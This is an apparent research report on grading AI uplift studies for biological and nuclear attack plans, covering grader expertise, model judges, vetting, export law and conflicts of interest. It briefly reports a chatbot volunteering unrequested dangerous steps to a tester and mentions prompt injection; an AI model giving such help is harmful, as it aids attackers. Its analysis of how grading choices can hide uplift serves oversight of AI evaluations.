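An expert who judges 81% of individual statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right, and a model that judges 92% correctly would get about 56%. Novices who score 5.1% would judge about 65% of the statements correctly, where guessing gives 50%. These figures are illustrative, because statements within a question are related and their number varies. A grader reading a step in a plan does something close to deciding whether a statement is true, and on that measure the experts trail the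 models by much less than their test scores suggest.

Even so, judging four statements in five correctly isn't good enough for a long plan. A grader who missed one error in five would miss the only fatal error in a plan 20% of the time. Two graders who missed errors independently would both miss it only 4% of the time, but graders with similar training tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

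A high test score doesn't make someone a good grader either. Graders also have to judge what a beginner could do, apply the rubric consistently from the first plan to the fiftieth, and estimate probabilities sensibly. Virologists misjudged what beginners could do when they predicted how many would complete the laboratory trial. To find out how well specialists grade, researchers would have to give them plans whose strengths and weaknesses are already known.

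### Do more skilled people grade better?

Medical schools have studied a similar problem, because the senior doctors who grade trainees may themselves differ in the skills they grade. *What Drives Faculty Ratings of Residents' Clinical Skills?* (Kogan, Hess and colleagues, 2010) tested 44 internal medicine specialists. Each doctor first examined eight actors playing patients, to measure the doctor's own skill, and then rated trainees shown with patients in four videos.

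Doctors who were better at taking a patient's history gave the trainees lower ratings for interviewing. The correlation was −0.55, so differences in the doctors' own skill accounted for about 30% of the variation in these ratings. Correlations for physical examination and organisation were in the same direction but weaker. The doctors' years of experience made no detectable difference. Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of −0.49 for interviewing in a conference version of the work, which included 43 doctors and adjusted for experience of supervising trainees.

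As in the studies of grant reviewers, people who knew more were harsher, and the data don't show whose ratings were more accurate. A highly skilled doctor may expect too much of a trainee.

The finding about experience may be more useful to organisers of uplift studies. They usually choose graders by degrees and years of service, as Gupta and colleagues did when they accepted decades of reactor work as a qualification. Kogan and colleagues studied only 44 doctors, so they could have missed a modest effect of experience. But their result suggests that organisers would learn more by testing what graders can do now, for example by asking them to correct a flawed protocol for harmless laboratory work.

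Psychologists have also studied what happens when graders know very little. Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999) reports four studies in which people in the lowest quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

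Critics object to how this overconfidence was measured. An article in Fortune (2023) points out that people in the bottom quarter must average around the 12th percentile, so they will seem very overconfident if everyone believes they are a little above average. The highest scorers put themselves at only the 68th percentile, not far above the lowest scorers' guess.

This criticism doesn't apply to a lesser-known part of the research that is closer to grading. Kruger and Dunning invited 17 low scorers and 19 high scorers on the grammar test to come back and mark other students' tests. The low scorers marked less accurately. The sample is small, and the gap between weak and strong students may be much wider than the one between a doctoral student and a senior virologist. The result supports requiring graders to know the subject fairly well, but it doesn't show that they need to know more than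 the person they are grading.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Experiments with language models as judges allow a more direct test, because researchers can vary a judge's ability independently of the information it receives. Models and people make different mistakes, so the results are only suggestive for human graders.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that access to source material mattered more than ability when model judges looked for errors in texts that other models had written from that material. Judges were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge finds most of the real errors without reporting many false ones. The most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source material, while a mid-tier judge that had it scored 0.336. Both scores are low.

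Organisers who can't find the most knowledgeable graders could instead give a competent scientist the relevant papers and enough time, though collecting those papers in one place may create an information hazard.

But reference material doesn't always help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested models of different strengths as judges of 120 records of AI agents at work, with and without the policy document the agents had to follow. The document did not change the weaker judge's performance. It made the stronger judge stricter, but no better at telling good work from bad.

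The difference may arise because a judge can compare a text with its source line by line, but has to interpret a policy and apply it to a new situation. A rubric for attack plans is more like the policy than the source. If human graders respond in the same way, a more detailed rubric might lower everyone's scores without making the comparison between arms more accurate.

Even capable judges overlook many errors. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) introduced one known failure into each of a set of records of AI research agents and tested whether model judges noticed it. The best scores were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on the quality of the final report. Several leading models detected structural faults more easily than claims the evidence did not support. A grader of attack plans could have the same weakness, since a missing section is easier to see than an unsupported claim in a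 complete, tidy plan.

There is also some evidence that weak judges can usefully judge stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a setup in which stronger models argue against each other and a weaker one decides. The arguments can help the judge notice a flaw it would have missed alone. Two specialists could likewise argue for and against a plan in front of a less specialised grader. But in a study of attack plans, the specialists' arguments would spell out what was wrong and how to fix it, so organisers could use this method only with people they already trusted with such knowledge.

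The opposite assumption, that someone who can do a task can also judge it, is just as doubtful. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) criticises researchers for accepting models as judges because they can do the task and give coherent explanations, since wrong explanations often sound coherent too. The same caution applies to eminent specialists. Their impressive careers and fluent explanations of scores are reasons to expect good grading, but nobody has measured how well they grade.

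### When a less expert grader is enough

Graders don't need to know more than the participants when they only have to check for specific, agreed items. A careful person with modest training can check whether a plan includes a budget or covers every stage. They can also check technical items against a clear reference, as long as they don't have to judge answers the reference doesn't cover.

Less expert graders can also remove hopeless plans, as the model judge did in the teaching competition. Lin and colleagues used the model, their cheapest judge, for all the videos, members of the public for the ten best systems, and a panel of ten teachers, school principals and professors for the three finalists. The panel ranked the videos directly instead of scoring them, which suits strong work because the judges don't have to decide what a 7 or a 9 means. An uplift study could have specialists rank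 its best plans in the same way, but it would still need ordinary scores to calculate an average for each arm.

A less expert grader is good enough to compare arms when nearly all the plans are clearly below the grader's ceiling. To estimate that ceiling before the study starts, organisers could take protocols for harmless laboratory work at several levels of quality and make two versions of each, one of which they know to be better. The grader then tries to identify the better version. Someone who is guessing has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right out of 20.

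A grader who reliably picks the better of two mediocre protocols but guesses between two strong ones has a ceiling somewhere in between. Few plans may come near that ceiling if the participants are beginners with a weak model, but many may exceed it if the participants have doctorates or the model outperforms specialists, and the organisers will need a stronger grader for those. They should check whether the grader is still adequate before each new study, because a newer model may help people write plans above a ceiling that earlier plans never reached.

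## How are graders vetted before they see dangerous material?

Vetting means checking a grader's identity, background, credentials and trustworthiness before giving them access to dangerous material. By the end of an uplift study, a grader may understand the attack better than any participant. A participant writes one or two plans, but by the earlier estimate, each of Amazon's biologists read about 31, all for the same agent and budget, and judged which stages of each would work.

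### What graders learn

Most plans in these studies are poor, and a single one would be of little use to an attacker. A set of plans is more dangerous, because different writers get different stages right. Suppose that a plan has five stages and that one plan in five handles any given stage well. If the stages are independent, the chance that a single plan gets everything right is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But a grader who reads 31 plans is almost certain to see at least one good version of every stage:

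P(good version of all five stages) = (1 − 0.8³¹)⁵ ≈ 0.995

A grader could therefore read 31 plans that would all fail and still assemble one that might work. The numbers are invented, and good stages from different plans don't always fit together. The grader also has to recognise the good stages, but organisers choose graders for this ability.

The scores are also sensitive. Amazon's graders rated every stage of every plan, so someone who stole both the plans and the scores could pick the highest-scoring version of each stage without knowing any biology. Written corrections would be even more sensitive, because if a plan fails over one mistake and the grader's notes explain how to fix it, someone who stole both might have a working plan.

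A rubric summarizes what specialists think a working plan needs, and more people may see it than see the plans. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, the rubric's writers gave it to a separate scorer and perhaps also to the client.

Transcripts of participants' conversations with the model can contain details that their plans leave out. Gupta and colleagues collected 6,829 conversations, with 27,766 prompts and responses. Graders who score plans blind shouldn't see transcripts, which would reveal which study arm a plan came from. But the graders in this study also rated the quality of the model's instruction. The paper describes this as a rating of plans in one place and of sampled conversations in another, so some graders may have read transcripts.

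How much this material adds to a specialist's knowledge is debatable. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were easier to find online than it had expected, and thought that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. A virologist who grades beginners' plans probably learns little virology but may learn a good deal about acquisition or evading the police, so exposure matters most for graders who read the whole threat chain.

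### What each check can find

The simplest checks confirm that graders are who they claim to be and have the degrees and jobs they list. Checking a passport, calling the university and looking at the candidate's publications will catch most impostors and inflated CVs, but not a real virologist with bad intentions. Organisers who recruit partly through social media, as Gupta and colleagues did, need these checks more than those who hire people they already know.

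References can reveal problems that never reach an official record, such as carelessness with confidential work or a grudge against a former employer. But candidates choose their own referees, and in a field this small a referee may be a friend. Organisers learn more if they also call someone the candidate didn't name and ask whether the candidate has ever broken a safety or confidentiality rule.

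A confidentiality agreement screens out almost no one who plans to leak, because such a person will sign it anyway. Honest graders do learn from it what they mustn't discuss, and it gives the organisers a legal claim against anyone who breaks it, although legal action can't undo a leak. Training makes the agreement more useful. In OpenAI's study, Gryphon Scientific taught participants that their work could help an attacker even if it came from open sources, and told them not to discuss the content, post it online or save it. Graders need the same training, because specialists used to reading published papers may see nothing secret in them.

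Criminal-record checks find convictions, and employment checks find dismissals and unexplained gaps. Both miss misconduct that nobody reported or prosecuted, and organisers may struggle to get records from other countries. Few people with a doctorate in virology have a serious criminal record, so passing these checks is weak evidence of good intentions. If 10 candidates in 10,000 were dangerous and one of the ten had a record, checking everyone would still miss nine dangerous candidates.

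Government clearance is the most thorough form of vetting. Depending on the level, investigators look at finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and may interview the candidate and people who know them. Investigators can discover debts that make someone easy to bribe, hidden ties to a foreign state, or lies on an earlier form.

Even this works poorly against a trusted insider, who may have had no bad intentions when investigators looked, or may have hidden them well. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 were sent by Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for decades at a US Army biodefence laboratory and had been trusted with anthrax for most of his career. He died in 2008 before any trial, and some of his colleagues disputed the FBI's conclusion.

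Organisers also need controls that work whatever a grader intends. They can show plans only on a platform that blocks copying and logs what each person opens, or have graders work in a supervised room without phones. Neither measure stops graders from remembering what they read.

### Vetting in the published studies

OpenAI describes its vetting in detail, but only for participants. All of them were US citizens or permanent residents, passed a criminal background check, signed a non-disclosure agreement and gave informed consent. They also took training in dual-use research, confidentiality and the use of language models. The fifty biologists had extra security because half of them used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. They worked at a secure site where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens. That model was available only through an encrypted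 connection and only during the experiment.

OpenAI mentions no such checks on the two people who scored the answers. Gryphon Scientific had probably vetted the main scorer as a member of its staff, but this is a guess. OpenAI took the most security precautions with the participants who could get the most dangerous answers. By that logic, it should have treated the scorers just as strictly, because the main scorer read about a hundred answers to each task, while each participant wrote one.

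Gupta and colleagues write that they manually vetted everyone who registered to take part. They asked registrants about their citizenship, age, military and organisational affiliations, coursework and experience with language models, then confirmed that each person met the entry criteria. This vetting showed that participants knew neither too much nor too little for the study, but gave little evidence of whether they could be trusted. The paper lists graders' qualifications but mentions no background checks on them.

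Both companies may have done more than they published, but readers can't judge whether the vetting matched the exposure.

OpenAI also limited the number of participants partly for security. Each repeat of the study exposes a new group of people to dangerous information, and so do other developers' studies. The same reasoning favours reusing a small panel of graders across several studies. But scoring a plan reliably takes several graders, and graders who work for every developer may be less independent of them.

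### Which rules apply to grading

American law is much stricter about handling dangerous agents than about reading plans to use them. Laboratories must register to hold anything on the government's list of select agents and toxins. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* bars anyone from access to these materials without government approval, which follows a security risk assessment. The regulation defines access as possessing an agent or toxin, or being able to gain possession of it. Reading a plan doesn't give a grader access in this sense, so grading doesn't require the assessment.

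The government applies the same test to visitors. They need approval to enter a registered laboratory if they could get hold of an agent there, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. A policy statement from the program also allows for cases in which a laboratory admits a "restricted person", whom the law bars from access to the agents, to an area that contains them.

A developer that holds no select agents probably couldn't put its graders through this security risk assessment, because the process is for people whom a registered laboratory says have a legitimate need for access. Some graders will already have approval through their laboratory jobs. Organisers may take this as a good sign, though it is a limited one. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* explains that an FBI unit looks for people whom the law prohibits from access, and an archived page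 with the same title calls this an electronic records check.

The government can also refuse people whom police or intelligence agencies reasonably suspect of terrorist crimes, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation or of being a foreign power's agent. Someone who has no record and has aroused no suspicion will pass. Approval lasts at most three years. The FAQ also mentions suitability programmes that laboratories run themselves, which suggests regulators don't consider the records check enough.

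Export controls are more likely to affect graders, because a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which can happen in an oral briefing, counts as a "deemed export" to the country of that person's latest citizenship or permanent residence, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*. The rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. OpenAI's participants were all citizens or permanent residents, so they raised no deemed-export problem, though OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason for requiring that status.

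Whether a company needs a licence depends on the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* lists chemical and biological warfare and nuclear proliferation among the control categories that tend to require one. But the rules don't cover most published information, and Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists books, journal articles and unrestricted websites among the sources that may qualify for this exclusion. A plan that a beginner compiles from the internet therefore probably contains little that needs a licence.

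A grader's additions are riskier, because a specialist who corrects a step using unpublished knowledge from an industrial job may release controlled technology to any foreign national who reads the note. The exemption for fundamental research may not help, because it covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and nobody intends to publish attack plans. It is also unclear how the rules treat a model's answer that combines public facts in a way nobody has published. An organiser with foreign graders should get legal advice before the study starts.

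The controls also continue to apply abroad. If a developer sends controlled material to a British grader in London, and the grader shows it to a colleague from a third country, that disclosure may count as a "deemed re-export".

In most fields, the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their materials is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. The government has long held that this includes information private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 it tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the courts never made a final ruling on the question.

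As the government interprets the law, a participant's plan or a model's answer could be classified even if nobody in the study had ever held a clearance. Gupta and colleagues left weapon design out of their nuclear scenario because they regard smuggling as the main risk, but this also kept the study away from the subject the law restricts most.

US law requires graders of chemical and biological plans to hold a security clearance only if the work involves classified information. An ordinary private study involves none unless someone discloses some. A former weapons scientist might do so when explaining a low score, since even confirming that a published method doesn't work can reveal classified information.

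The United Kingdom has several levels of vetting. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which is not formally a clearance, covers identity, employment history, the right to work and unspent convictions. A Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who work near likely targets or have access to material that terrorists would value. A Security Check adds a credit check and allows regular access to secret material. Developed Vetting, for regular access to top-secret material, includes a detailed interview and enquiries with referees. The Counter-Terrorist Check's purpose is a good fit for graders who would see attack plans, but a private developer can't order one for them itself, because a government body or an approved contractor has to sponsor it.

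| Rule | What triggers it | Does it govern unclassified grading? |
|---|---|---|
| US security risk assessment | Possession of a select agent or toxin, or the ability to gain it | No |
| US deemed-export rule | Release of controlled, non-public technology to a foreign national | Sometimes |
| US Restricted Data | Information about nuclear weapon design or the production of weapon materials | It may make a privately written plan classified |
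| US security clearance | Access to classified information | No, unless a government partner requires it |
| UK security vetting | Government-sponsored work with sensitive material or sites | No, unless a government partner requires it |

The law therefore leaves most vetting of chemical and biological graders to the organisers.

### Limiting what graders write and read

Since no check reliably finds an insider, organisers also try to reduce what an insider could take away.

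Amazon's instruction not to say which steps were missing or wrong keeps corrections out of the study's files, but the graders still know them. It also leaves no record of why two graders disagree. When two graders disagree strongly about an important plan, they could explain their reasoning to each other in a secure room without taking notes. Each would then learn any flaw the other had found, so organisers should do this rarely.

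The instruction also doesn't protect the scores. Organisers can store plans and scores separately, under different people's control, and link them only by code numbers. They could destroy the plans after the analysis, but then nobody could regrade a sample if someone questioned the result.

Nemesys Insights left key indicators out of the rubric for the Beam trial. This keeps dangerous details out of a document that many people handle, but it can hide a difference between the trial's arms. Suppose a working plan needs 18 elements and the rubric lists 14. If a model helps people only with the other four, both arms will get the same scores and the study will miss the uplift. The experts left those indicators out because they were dangerous to write down, so help with them may be the most dangerous help a model can give.

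One or two thoroughly vetted specialists could keep the omitted indicators to themselves and apply them only to the plans that scored well on the other indicators. In the Beam trial, this would have meant rereading three plans.

Dividing the plans among more graders means each one sees less, but it can increase the number of people who know how to do every stage. In the earlier example, 12 graders read 31 plans each, and nearly all of them saw a good version of every stage. If 48 graders read eight plans each, the chance of this falls to about 40% per person, but about 19 people would still see a good version of every stage.

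Assigning graders by stage matches them to their specialties and also helps security, because no stage specialist would see a whole plan. OpenAI used a different agent for each task, so even a scorer who read everything would not see a whole plan for any one agent.

Both designs make the scoring less complete. OpenAI's study couldn't show whether anyone could write a complete, consistent plan, because nobody wrote one. If each grader specialises in one stage, somebody still has to read whole plans to check that the stages fit together. Organisers could reserve the most demanding vetting for that person instead of clearing a dozen people.

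### What clearance costs

Clearing a whole panel has serious drawbacks. The first is delay, since investigations can take months and candidates can't apply for a clearance themselves. A developer that needs results within six weeks can use only people who already hold one.

Developers could save time by relying on earlier vetting, as laboratories can under the select agent rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. People approved under those rules can ask the government to confirm their approval to another registered laboratory for a set period, and their own laboratory must immediately tell the other one if it ends their access. A government institute could similarly keep a register of vetted graders and confirm their status to developers on request, but developers would then have even less reason to look for new graders.

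Nationality rules exclude many good candidates. US clearances generally go only to citizens, and the UK usually expects several years of residence. The US citizenship requirement rules out many foreign doctoral students and young researchers at American universities, although Amazon's entry criteria would have accepted some of them as graders. In a specialty with only a few dozen suitable people, losing a handful could leave a stage with no matched grader. OpenAI's looser rule for participants also admitted permanent residents.

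Graders with security clearances also tend to come from defence laboratories, the military and intelligence agencies. Most of them may therefore find it hard to judge what one person could improvise, as veterans of weapons programmes do.

Finally, outsiders may be unable to check the result. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. One interviewee said that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. If graders can explain a low score only to people with clearance, other readers can't tell whether the plan deserved it.

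Some of this secrecy is avoidable. McCaslin and colleagues accept a heavily redacted example question as long as readers can still see how complex the task is, and organisers could publish a similarly redacted graded plan. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that a study can give different amounts of detail to different audiences, and one proposed advisory boards of scientific and security experts to help decide what is safe to release. An independent body could vouch for the details that must stay secret, but to check the scores it would need someone able to grade the plans, who would probably come from the same small group of cleared specialists.

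## How independent are graders of the company whose model is tested?

Developers ran six of the eleven uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues list in their comparison table. In such studies, the company that pays for the grading may have to delay or restrict its own product if the scores are high.

A grader has a conflict of interest if a financial, professional or intellectual stake could sway their scores. The term describes the grader's situation, not their conduct, so someone with a conflict may still score every plan fairly. Scores can also be wrong when the grader has no conflict.

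### Reasons to score low and reasons to score high

A developer's money may make graders lenient towards its model. When they grade attack plans, leniency would mean scoring too low, since low scores suggest that the model gives little help. Some graders, however, may have stakes that give them a reason to score high.

| Stake | How it could sway scores |
|---|---|
| Employment by the developer | Down, to avoid delaying the product, or up, if the grader's team exists to find dangers |
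| Shares in the developer | Down |
| Shares in a rival | Up |
| A fee for grading | Little, if it is fixed in advance and the grader doesn't expect more work |
| Hope of further contracts or a job | Towards whatever the grader thinks the client wants |
| Authorship of the rubric or method | Towards results that make the method look useful |
| Grants or a reputation built on warning of the danger | Up |
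| A reputation built on dismissing the danger | Down |

The effect of a grader's hope for future work is hard to assess because the grader has to guess what the company wants. Its safety staff may prefer a specialist who finds problems, while a manager with a release date to meet may not. OpenAI ended its 2024 report by inviting readers to apply for jobs on the team responsible for such tests, so any specialist in the field could see the company as a possible employer.

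Intellectual stakes are the hardest to avoid. Anyone who has worked on biological weapons for twenty years has opinions about how easily a beginner could make one, and may have defended those opinions in print. Excluding everyone who has published a view would leave mostly people who know too little to grade.

### Who has worked for whom

Gryphon Scientific supplied OpenAI with the main scorer, tasks, rubrics and participant training. It also ran the ethics review, and its founder, Rocco Casagrande, is one of the report's 13 authors. A scorer who found that the rubric worked badly would therefore have had to criticise their own employer's work. The arrangement still made sense, since few firms could have done any of these jobs. Deloitte bought Gryphon's business later in 2024.

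The Amazon study has eleven authors. Four work for Nemesys Insights, and the other seven worked for Amazon at the time. Nemesys also built the rubric for Reflection's trial of Beam, so it has shaped the grading for at least two developers. Gupta and colleagues chose the threshold of 10% expert-level ratings after discussion with subject-matter experts. They don't say whether any of the graders were among these experts. If any were, those graders helped set the standard and then judged whether the model had reached it.

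Despite these ties, the study reported material uplift in the radiological field, an unfavorable result for Amazon. Before publication, Amazon changed the model, which then fell below the thresholds in a repeat of the test. The paper doesn't identify who graded the repeat. If the graders knew it was a repeat, they would also have known which result Amazon wanted.

Other evaluators also have several clients. AI companies often use outside specialists such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio to test for biological risks, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* (2026). An evaluator with five clients can survive losing one, but may worry that all five will hear it is difficult to work with. Red Queen Bio also has an ownership tie to OpenAI, which led a $15 million investment in the company in 2025. An investor and a client are normally separate parties,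 though the investment doesn't show that anyone at Red Queen Bio has softened a finding.

A developer may use independent evaluators for one risk and not for another. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, tested Beam before its release. Gray Swan looked at weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model, and Irregular looked at cyber abilities. Their involvement doesn't show whether the unnamed person who scored the biological plans was independent of the developer.

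People also move between evaluators and developers. A study by Zhang and colleagues on novices and biology tests found that leading models, including one of OpenAI's, helped novices a great deal. Its lead author worked at the company Scale AI when the study appeared in February 2026, and joined OpenAI in June, Hindustan Times reports. In this case, reporting a large uplift did not prevent a developer from hiring the researcher.

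Some advisers criticise the companies openly. In April 2026 the New York Times interviewed biosecurity experts who consult for AI companies and test their products. According to SFist's summary, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman described a chatbot that gave him steps he hadn't asked about. He said the company added safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. The companies replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

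Relman's example shows that an adviser can publicly disagree with a company, but not how common this is. Satisfied advisers have little reason to contact a newspaper, and confidentiality agreements may keep some dissatisfied ones quiet. These experts were also probing chatbots for dangerous answers, not scoring plans without knowing which study arm produced them.

### What blinding fixes

A grader who can't tell which plans came from the model can't favour or penalise them. How much protection this gives depends on how well the grader can guess. Suppose a grader wants the model to look harmless and takes *b* points off every plan they believe was written with it. If the grader guesses correctly with probability *p* in both arms, the model arm loses *pb* points on average and the internet-only arm loses (1 − *p*)*b*. The measured uplift therefore changes by

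change in uplift = −*b*(2*p* − 1)

If the grader is only guessing, *p* is 0.5 and the change is zero. If the writing style lets the grader guess correctly 70% of the time, taking one point off each plan they believe is AI-assisted lowers the measured uplift by 0.4. A true uplift of 1.2 points would then appear as 0.8, below the one-point minimum in the Amazon study. Organisers can measure *p* by asking graders to guess each plan's arm after scoring it. Neither OpenAI nor Gupta and colleagues report doing so.

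A grader who is equally lenient or equally harsh toward every plan doesn't change the difference between the arms' average scores, but does change how many plans reach a fixed score. In the invented example below, each arm has 100 plans, and a plan counts as expert-level if it scores at least 8 out of 10. The three graders rank the plans in the same order, but one scores each plan a point lower than the neutral grader does, and another scores each a point higher.

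| Grader | Average, internet only | Average, with model | Uplift | Expert-level plans, internet only | Expert-level plans, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Neutral | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3% | 6% |
| Lenient | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8% | 15% |

All three graders find an uplift of one point. But if the threshold is that at least 10% of model-assisted plans are expert-level, the model reaches it only with the lenient grader. A specialist who sincerely believes such attacks are easy could produce this result without favouring either arm.

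The difference between the last two columns also grows, from 1 percentage point with the harsh grader to 7 with the lenient one. Leniency can therefore distort even a comparison between groups if researchers compare how many participants reach a cutoff score. OpenAI made this kind of comparison as a secondary analysis, counting the participants in each group who scored at least 8 for accuracy. More participants reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, but the differences were not statistically significant.

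Graders may not have been blinded for Amazon's 10% threshold. Gupta and colleagues describe graders giving the expertise rating to model-assisted work. If graders rated only that work, they knew that a model had been involved, and no other arm's scores could offset any leniency.

### Choices made before grading starts

Blinding graders does not prevent bias in the choice of tasks, rubric, time limit or graders, because someone makes those choices before grading begins. For example, if twelve qualified specialists graded the same set of plans, the strictest might call 3% of them expert-level and the most lenient 20%. A developer could then hire the three strictest to stay below a 10% threshold, or a campaign group could hire the three most lenient to exceed it, even if every grader were honest and fully blinded.

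The rule for interpreting the scores matters as much. Amazon's requirement that an improvement appear in both new and revised plans, and its statistical correction for making many comparisons, reduce false alarms but make a real uplift easier to miss. Gupta and colleagues set their criteria before collecting the data, which prevented anyone from adjusting them to suit the results. But Amazon staff helped write the criteria, so the company had a say in how much evidence would be needed to count against its own model.

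A developer may also argue for a stricter test of its own product. OpenAI warned that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas missing a real danger could do far more harm. Its own results looked more reassuring under the standard methods, so the warning went against its apparent commercial interest.

Organisers could also hide the client's identity from graders, who then couldn't adjust their scores to win that company's next contract. A contractor could arrange this fairly easily by paying the graders itself, although in such a small field some would probably work out who the client was. Amazon's model appeared to participants under the alias "FarSite" so that they would not recognise it or its developer, but the paper doesn't state whether the graders knew who the developer was.

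### What medicine has learned about sponsors

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship, because drug companies have paid for trials of their own products for decades. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they did no worse on standard quality checks and were more often properly blinded.

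The difference therefore probably came from factors that blinding doesn't affect. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a flattering outcome or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the difference may be innocent, if companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

Blinding is still well worth doing. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcomes. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36% on average, measured as an odds ratio. Assessing most of these outcomes required judgement, as grading an attack plan does.

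Many large trials also send patients' records to an independent committee, which decides, for example, whether a patient really had a heart attack. A 2016 Cochrane review compared the decisions of such committees with those of local assessors in 47 trials and found that the estimated treatment effect was the same on average. The local assessors were already blinded in most of the trials, so the review suggests that an outside panel adds little to a comparison between arms when blinding works. The review is much weaker evidence about absolute thresholds, because the ratio between arms can stay the same even if one panel is stricter than the other.

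Sponsorship is more worrying in uplift studies than in drug trials. A drug company usually needs its trial to find a difference, and carelessness makes differences harder to detect. An AI developer will usually prefer to find no difference, so having too few participants, inconsistent graders or a rubric that gives most plans zero can help it, even if nobody intends this. Outsiders also can't tell how many unpublished uplift studies a developer has run, whereas many drug trials must be publicly registered before they begin.

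There are too few uplift studies to repeat the Cochrane comparison. In the table by Gupta and colleagues, two of the six developer-run studies reported signs of substantial help (Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's study). Of the five studies by outside teams, the one by Zhang and colleagues also reported such signs, and the Los Alamos pilot had results that tended in the same direction. The remaining three found no significant effect on their main measure or had no control group. These results give no clear sign that developers find less uplift than outside teams do. But the studies tested different models on different tasks, and some outside teams also depended on developers for access.

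### What the rules require

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign the Code agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, sound information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets if they will see any. These qualifications don't limit fees or shareholdings, so any such limit has to come from the meaning of "independent". The Code also bars companies from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission.

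A company can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged acceptable. The second is when it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption could matter a great deal for attack plans, since few people can grade them and some already work for developers.

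The European think tank interface, which supported the requirement for outside testing against industry opposition, said it was arguably the most contentious part of the drafting. The think tank cited the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as reasons not to rely on a company's own checks. Enron and Wirecard also show the limits of outside checks, because the external auditors they paid approved their accounts for years.

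An Illinois law passed in 2026 requires large developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay for the audit but not make payment depend on the result. If these rules applied to evaluators of biological risk, OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio would probably disqualify the firm from evaluating OpenAI's models.

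But the rules apply to auditors, not graders. An auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls, notes any material deviations and recommends improvements, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. An auditor might check whether a company carried out the outside tests it had promised, but doesn't have to regrade the plans or investigate who scored them.

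Developers must also summarise the role of outside evaluators in their public reports, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These summaries could reveal which contractor ran a study, but may well leave out the individual graders. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, so if an auditor discovers that graders had undisclosed ties, the state may never see the details.

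WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate also complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Later amendments set out who qualifies. According to Latham & Watkins, an auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists, who might come from the same small group that grades for developers.

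In July 2026, neither California nor New York required an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so the companies decide how much outside assessment to promise. California's position may have changed since then, because two bills on outside assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, were still pending.

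### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A developer could report, without naming anyone, how many of its graders had worked for it, owned its shares or received money from it in the previous three years. Readers could then take those ties into account when judging the scores, but the conflicts would remain. Disclosure that covers only money can also mislead, because a grader with no financial ties may have built a career on one view of the risk.

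Paying graders through a third party weakens their link to the developer, but only if the third party also decides which graders to rehire. The Illinois rule prevents a developer from paying more for a favorable result. But the developer still chooses its auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. A shared fund with fixed contributions from all developers would reduce this pressure if the fund's managers picked the evaluators.

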